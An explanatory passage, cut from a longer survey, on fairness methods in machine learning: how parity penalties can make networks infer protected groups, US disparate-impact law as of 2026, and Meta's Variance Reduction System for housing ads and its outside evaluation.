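| Changed training labels | no | 8 | 4 |
| Parity penalty | no | 5 | 1 |

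The third method changes the labels of borderline training examples to favour the disadvantaged group. When several methods reached the same reduction, their accuracy was usually similar. The penalty offered a choice of only 12 weights, whereas the two-headed method allowed thousands of coefficients to be tried without retraining.

Lohaus and colleagues then chose a₁ and a₂ to imitate the decisions of each penalised network. In the main "attractive" experiment, the imitation disagreed with the penalised network about as often as a second penalised network did when trained from a different random start. They also recovered the decisions of an unpenalised network by removing the group term from a penalised one. The match was poorer for some other networks and tasks.

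Lohaus and colleagues used the imitation to test what would happen if someone appeared to belong to the other group, replacing each person's g(x) with the other group's median. For the fairest networks, this changed up to 30% of decisions when they were trained with the penalty and up to 35% when they were trained on changed labels. Retraining from a different random start changed only about 7%.

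Such large shares are expected when the original gap is wide. In the example with normal distributions and perfect knowledge of the groups, anyone with an original output between −0.5 and 0.5, which is 34% of each group, is approved in B and rejected in A. On a smile-detection task, where the penalty reduced the gap only from 0.15 to 0.10, few decisions changed and the test was inconclusive.

The experiment changes the imitation, not the penalised network, so it does not prove that the network computes a separate group term. The evidence also concerns the overall pattern of decisions. Lohaus and colleagues acknowledge that, because retraining changes some decisions anyway, they cannot say that a particular person received a different decision because of their sex.

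### Reaching parity without inferring the group

A model that does not receive the protected attribute has no parity gap if its other features carry no information about the group. Lipton and colleagues overlook this when they write that only trivial rules could achieve parity in that case.

A network can close a gap between the groups by giving everyone the same decision. It can also stop using a feature that differs between the groups, which reduces accuracy only slightly if that feature barely helps to predict the outcome. If the groups have different shares of positive outcomes, however, a network that satisfies parity must make some errors. If both groups have approval rate r, the error rate in each group is at least the distance between r and that group's share of positive outcomes. For example, if 40% of group A and 20% of group B would repay, the two error rates must add up to at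 least 0.20.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tried to remove group information from the network's internal representation altogether. To make the groups' outcomes differ more, they first deleted half of the positive examples from the group with fewer of them. The last column gives the AUC of the best attempt to recover the group, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

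| Data | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap | AUC for the task | AUC for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.40 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.40 | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.93 → 0.58 |
| Dutch census | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.90 → 0.71 | 0.77 → 0.52 |
| Chest X-rays (edema) | 0.15 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.84 → 0.83 | 0.98 → 0.62 |

Enforcing parity barely reduced accuracy on the X-rays, so a network does not always need easily readable group information in its last layer to achieve parity. But Parikh and colleagues point out that making the groups' representations match can require treating similar patients differently. Earlier layers may have to detect the group in order to remove that information before it reaches later layers. Parikh and colleagues also note that parity at a single threshold requires only equal approval rates, a much weaker condition than identical representations.

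### Evidence from larger models

No published study appears to have repeated the two-headed comparison on a large language model. The closest evidence comes from a hiring study, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), which tested 29 language models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters on artificial candidates for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

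In ten comparisons of the same model before and after this training, the advantages for women and Black candidates became about five times as large. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the training barely changed the influence of gender and race in the early layers but increased it in the later ones. However, the candidates' profiles stated their gender and race, so the models did not have to infer them, and the training did not include a parity penalty. The study shows only that training on human norms can increase the influence of group membership.

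Researchers can also edit group information inside language models. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) warns that the internal representation of race used to reduce bias could also be used to manipulate decisions.

### Hidden or open use of group membership

US anti-discrimination law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because they belong to a protected group. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification. Since 1991, Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, has also prohibited using different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

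Several machine learning papers assume that a model cannot commit disparate treatment if it never receives the protected attribute. Lohaus and colleagues disagree, because courts have accepted evidence of proxies and of systematic differences in treatment. In *Hunt v. Cromartie*, for example, the plaintiffs showed that location had served as a proxy for race. The merged two-headed network applies different cut-offs to inferred groups, and some penalised networks make nearly the same decisions as it does. Lohaus and colleagues conclude that those networks probably also commit disparate treatment.

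They see a narrow defence when the training labels are biased, because two people with the same score may not be equally qualified. They do not extend their conclusion to every fairness method, and consider criteria that equalise error rates less vulnerable.

Legal scholars also disagree. According to Lohaus and colleagues' summary, Kroll and colleagues consider it safer to build non-discrimination into a model's design than to adjust scores afterwards. Bent argues that training with racial data and any fairness constraint already shows an intent to treat races differently. Hellman holds that intent matters, so even using a protected attribute at decision time can sometimes be acceptable.

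Lipton and colleagues argue for using group membership openly. They prove that separate thresholds for each group give the highest accuracy for a given limit on the parity gap. These thresholds preserve the ranking within each group, and a designer can set them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a favourable decision. On US income data, separate thresholds raised the ratio of the groups' rates to 53%, while the covariance constraint reached 29% at the same accuracy. Policymakers can also debate two cut-offs more easily than a penalty weight. Hidden use of membership gives designers a reason to add features that predict group membership but not the outcome.

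Openly using group membership may be illegal, however, and requires knowing each applicant's group. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes using group data, or estimates of it, only offline, to detect proxies and train a separate model that adjusts them. The decision model never receives the group data, although by Lohaus and colleagues' argument, this alone does not rule out disparate treatment. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that parity between estimated groups does not guarantee parity between the actual ones.

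### The law in 2026

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate liability for it as far as possible. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) says the order tells agencies to give enforcement a low priority. The order also instructs the Attorney General to repeal or amend the relevant regulations under Title VI, which prohibits discrimination by race or national origin. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025) quotes the order's argument that such liability "all but requires individuals and businesses to consider race". A parity penalty that makes a network infer race would be an example of such a requirement.

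Several agencies have since changed their rules or enforcement:

- The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- In July, the Education Department stopped treating school policies with unequal effects as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, as Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, reported.
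- The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

In its June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines, the Office of Legal Counsel also proposed a narrower reading of Title VII. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that, under this reading, an employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. A worker would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective, less harmful alternative exists.

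Title VII remains in force, and many states have similar laws. The executive order asks the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides those state laws, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. The Supreme Court is also due to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions case. The ruling could affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

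For US employers, the changes reduce the legal pressure to close a parity gap but leave the ban on different cut-offs in place. This makes a penalty that works by inferring race or sex harder to justify legally. EU law allows more latitude in correcting indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact, so the same network may be easier to defend there.

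## A deployed system: Meta's reduction of demographic variance in housing advertisements

From 2023, Meta used a fairness score to influence who saw housing advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in the United States. The score resulted from a lawsuit filed in June 2022, in which the Justice Department accused the company of violating the Fair Housing Act through its targeting options and the algorithms that chose which users saw each advertisement. It was the department's first case against algorithmic discrimination under that act. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled the same day. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the highest the act then allowed, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System.

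### From a prohibition to a number

The Fair Housing Act sets no numerical limit on how unevenly an advertisement may reach different groups. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) supplied the basis for such a limit by comparing two audiences. An advertisement's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and saw at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. Its actual audience is the eligible users who saw that particular advertisement. Each eligible user is weighted by the number of advertisements they saw in those 30 days.

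The two sides agreed on targets in January 2023. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe the score and the system that Meta built to reduce it. An impression is one display of an advertisement to one user. Let e_g be group g's share of all impressions in the eligible audience, and d_g its share of the impressions of the advertisement in question. Then:

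variance = ½ × Σ|d_g − e_g|, summed over the groups

Demographic variance here means the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two distributions to match. It is different from the variance used in statistics.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men are eligible to see an advertisement for a flat. Over the past 30 days, the women saw an average of 330 advertisements each and the men 270, so the women's eligible share is 330/600 = 0.55. If women receive 680 of the advertisement's 1,000 impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.13 + 0.13) = 0.13. Matching the eligible audience would mean moving 130 impressions from women to men.

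A variance of zero is a form of demographic parity, because the advertisement then makes up the same share of what each group sees. With two groups, the score equals Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted violation divided by the overall rate, so it is also lenient about small groups. The variance can be as low as 0.05 even when a group with an eligible share of 5% never sees the advertisement.

### Estimating race and protecting privacy

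Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but does not record their race. It estimates race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census data on surnames and postal areas into a probability for each racial group. Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability exceeds 50%.

Assigning people to the wrong group can hide part of a disparity. Suppose two groups each make up half of the eligible audience, and the method assigns 20% of each group to the other, regardless of who saw the advertisement. If one group receives 66% of the impressions, the true variance is 0.16. The measured share is 0.66 × 0.8 + 0.34 × 0.2 = 0.596, so the measured variance is 0.096. Real errors depend on surname and neighbourhood, which may also affect delivery, so they could make the measured variance too high or too low.

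Meta also adds random noise to each group's impression counts, a technique called differential privacy. It updates the counts only after a batch of impressions, which makes it hard to work out any one person's estimated race from a change in the totals. The noise averages zero, but it usually raises the score because the score uses absolute values. Small batches make a fair model look unfair in the same way.

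The consulting firm Guidehouse, the settlement's independent reviewer, measured this effect on artificial data. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) reports that noise raised the average variance for estimated race from 5.0% to 6.7% and reduced the share of advertisements with a variance of at most 5% from 54% to 33%. For one advertisement, the score ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on identical data.

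Noise therefore tends to make Meta's results look worse. Advertisements with few impressions are an exception, because Meta does not let a noisy count fall below zero, which can lower the score.

### Learning to adjust bids

Before showing a user an advertisement, Meta runs an auction among the candidates. Each candidate's total bid is the value of the impression to the advertiser plus a measure of the user's experience. A slightly higher bid usually leaves the winner unchanged, so the slope of the outcome with respect to the bid is usually zero, as it is for a classifier's yes-or-no decisions. The outcome also depends on competing bids and on who opens the app, and Meta has no formula for either that it could differentiate.

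Timmaraju and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work. They chose it because their feedback on variance arrives late, in aggregate and with noise. The program, called a controller, considers each pairing of a user with a housing advertisement:

- It observes a summary of the user's activity, in the form of a list of numbers, and which groups the advertisement currently over-serves or under-serves. It does not observe the size of the imbalance.
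- It changes the advertiser's bid by multiplying it by a fixed factor. In past auctions, the factor for raising a bid would have put a housing advertisement first about 40% of the time. The factor for lowering a bid would have put it last about 85% of the time.
- It earns 1 point for each impression that goes to an under-served group and loses 1 for each that goes to an over-served group.

The controller receives only the total reward for each batch. If 7 of 10 impressions went to the under-served sex and 3 to the other, the reward is 4, plus noise. A neural network predicts a value for each of the 10 impressions, and training adjusts the network to reduce the gap between the sum of these predictions and the reward. This gap is differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so gradient descent works even though the auction cannot be differentiated. Over many batches, the network learns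 which kinds of users tend to add to the reward.

For sex, the ideal prediction is the probability that the user belongs to the under-served sex minus the probability that they belong to the other. The controller therefore learns to infer group membership from behaviour, much as Lohaus and colleagues' image networks did from photos. Timmaraju and colleagues excluded sex and race from the user summaries and emphasise that the system does not use them directly for individuals, but bids still rise or fall with an implicit estimate of each user's group.

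Separate controllers for sex and race vote on whether to raise each bid, and if they disagree, the system does not raise it. The version that can also lower bids replaces "no adjustment" with a reduction, so a disagreement would apparently lower the bid. This could reduce the number of people an advertisement reaches.

Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions on Meta's platforms for two weeks. The table shows how much each reduced the share of housing advertisements with a variance above 10%:

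| Version | Sex, simulation | Sex, live test | Race, simulation | Race, live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

The live results were weaker partly because the simulation did not fully reproduce real auctions.

### Targets and published results

The compliance targets specified what share of housing advertisements had to have a variance of at most 10% or 5%. They became stricter in stages. Meta reported its results every four months, and Guidehouse checked them. The table combines its first report with Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth:

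| Impressions | Score and limit | Target, Jan–Apr 2023 | Result | Target, May–Aug 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or more | Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| 300 or more | Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| 300 or more | Race, 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| 300 or more | Race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| Over 1,000 | Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
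| Over 1,000 | Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Over 1,000 | Race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Over 1,000 | Race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse published its reports in June and October 2023 and in March, June and October 2024, and verified compliance each time. Its figures matched Meta's exactly, but it calculated them from aggregate counts that Meta supplied, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the counts. However, Guidehouse also tested Meta's process on artificial data.

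### An outside test

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without access to Meta's data. They bought pairs of identical advertisements for products such as hair care and golf, and labelled one in each pair as housing to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the label and below 10% with it. For sex, the variance was already below 5% without the label in 15 of 18 pairs.

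Imana and colleagues could not see the eligible shares, so they used the average delivery of the labelled advertisements as the baseline. This favours the labelled advertisements, which are bound to lie close to their own average. However, the sizes of the audiences Meta matched to the researchers' lists gave almost the same baseline, which makes the finding on race fairly convincing.

The labelled advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement. The targets allow this "levelling down" because they do not require total impressions to stay the same. Every effect of the housing label is attributed here to the Variance Reduction System, though Meta might treat housing advertisements differently in other ways.

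Splitting a $20 budget equally among four campaigns, one for each combination of sex and race, usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Housing advertisers cannot target by sex or race, so Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets for them. Doing so would use group membership openly, which may carry its own legal risks.

Meta also announced plans to extend the system to employment and credit advertisements in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advertisement as employment or credit, Black users received 55% to 60% of its impressions, compared with 43% to 44% with the housing label and 60% to 65% with no label. This test used only one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests that the voluntary version for employment and credit was much weaker than the housing version.

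### What the targets leave out

A target of 81% puts no limit on the variance of the remaining 19% of advertisements. Among almost 33,000 political advertisements on Meta's platforms, Imana and colleagues found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. If housing advertisements follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the target while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues present this as a loophole and do not claim that Meta used it.

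One reply is that some allowance is necessary, because noise alone can push an advertisement over the limit. Meta's results were also slightly better for advertisements with over 1,000 impressions than for the wider category. But every advertisement in that group counts equally, whether it had 1,001 impressions or a million. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for several size ranges, which would largely close the loophole.

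The targets also cover only sex and estimated race, although the act protects other characteristics, including religion, disability and family status. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, objects that the system ignores combinations of characteristics. The variance can therefore be zero for sex and for race even if delivery is skewed for groups defined by both, a problem that Kearns and colleagues called fairness gerrymandering.

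### Whether the eligible audience is a fair baseline

If an advertiser's choices produce a mostly white eligible audience, a variance of zero preserves that imbalance. Timmaraju and colleagues defend using the eligible audience as the baseline, arguing that Meta already restricts targeting for housing ads and that the ranking algorithm does not affect who is eligible. Targeting also reflects practical limits, such as the region where a landlord has flats to let.

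These restrictions do not remove every imbalance. An advertiser can still choose a region where few Black people live, and people who do not use Meta's platforms are never eligible. Imana and colleagues uploaded lists with equal numbers of Black and white people, but Black people made up only about 43% of the accounts that Meta matched. The system then delivered about 42% of impressions to Black users, close to their share of the matched accounts, as designed. Correcting the baseline would require someone to decide what the right audience is, such as the region's population or the people looking for a home there.

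### Seeing an advertisement and finding a home

The score counts impressions, not people. If 100 men see an advertisement once each and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women have equal shares of the impressions. With equal eligible shares, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men saw the advertisement. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached instead, as does Ebadolahi.

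Even equal reach would not ensure equal access to housing, because a person who sees an advertisement may be unable to afford the rent or may face discrimination from the landlord. The settlement dealt with Meta's part in the process, and the Fair Housing Act still applies to landlords and lenders. It also required Meta to keep a public library where anyone could search active housing advertisements, including those the algorithm would not have shown them, though this helps only people who know about the library and use it.

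### After June 2026

The agreement was to last four years, and the Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would end on June 27, 2026. That date has passed, and neither side appears to have announced an extension, so the agreement has presumably expired. The last reviewer's report listed on the Justice Department's web page for the case is the fifth, which Guidehouse revised in December 2024. The page dates from January 2025, so reviews may have continued after that.

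Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, which it updated in May 2026, shortly before the agreement was due to end, still bars housing advertisers from targeting by sex or postal code, narrowing the age range or using "lookalike" audiences that resemble their existing customers. In the US, advertisers must also include everywhere within at least 15 miles of a chosen location. These rules control who is eligible to see an advertisement and do not mention the Variance Reduction System. Meta does not appear to have announced whether the system still runs. The agreement did not require Meta to keep it after the term ended, and federal agencies have since pulled back from enforcing rules against unequal effects.
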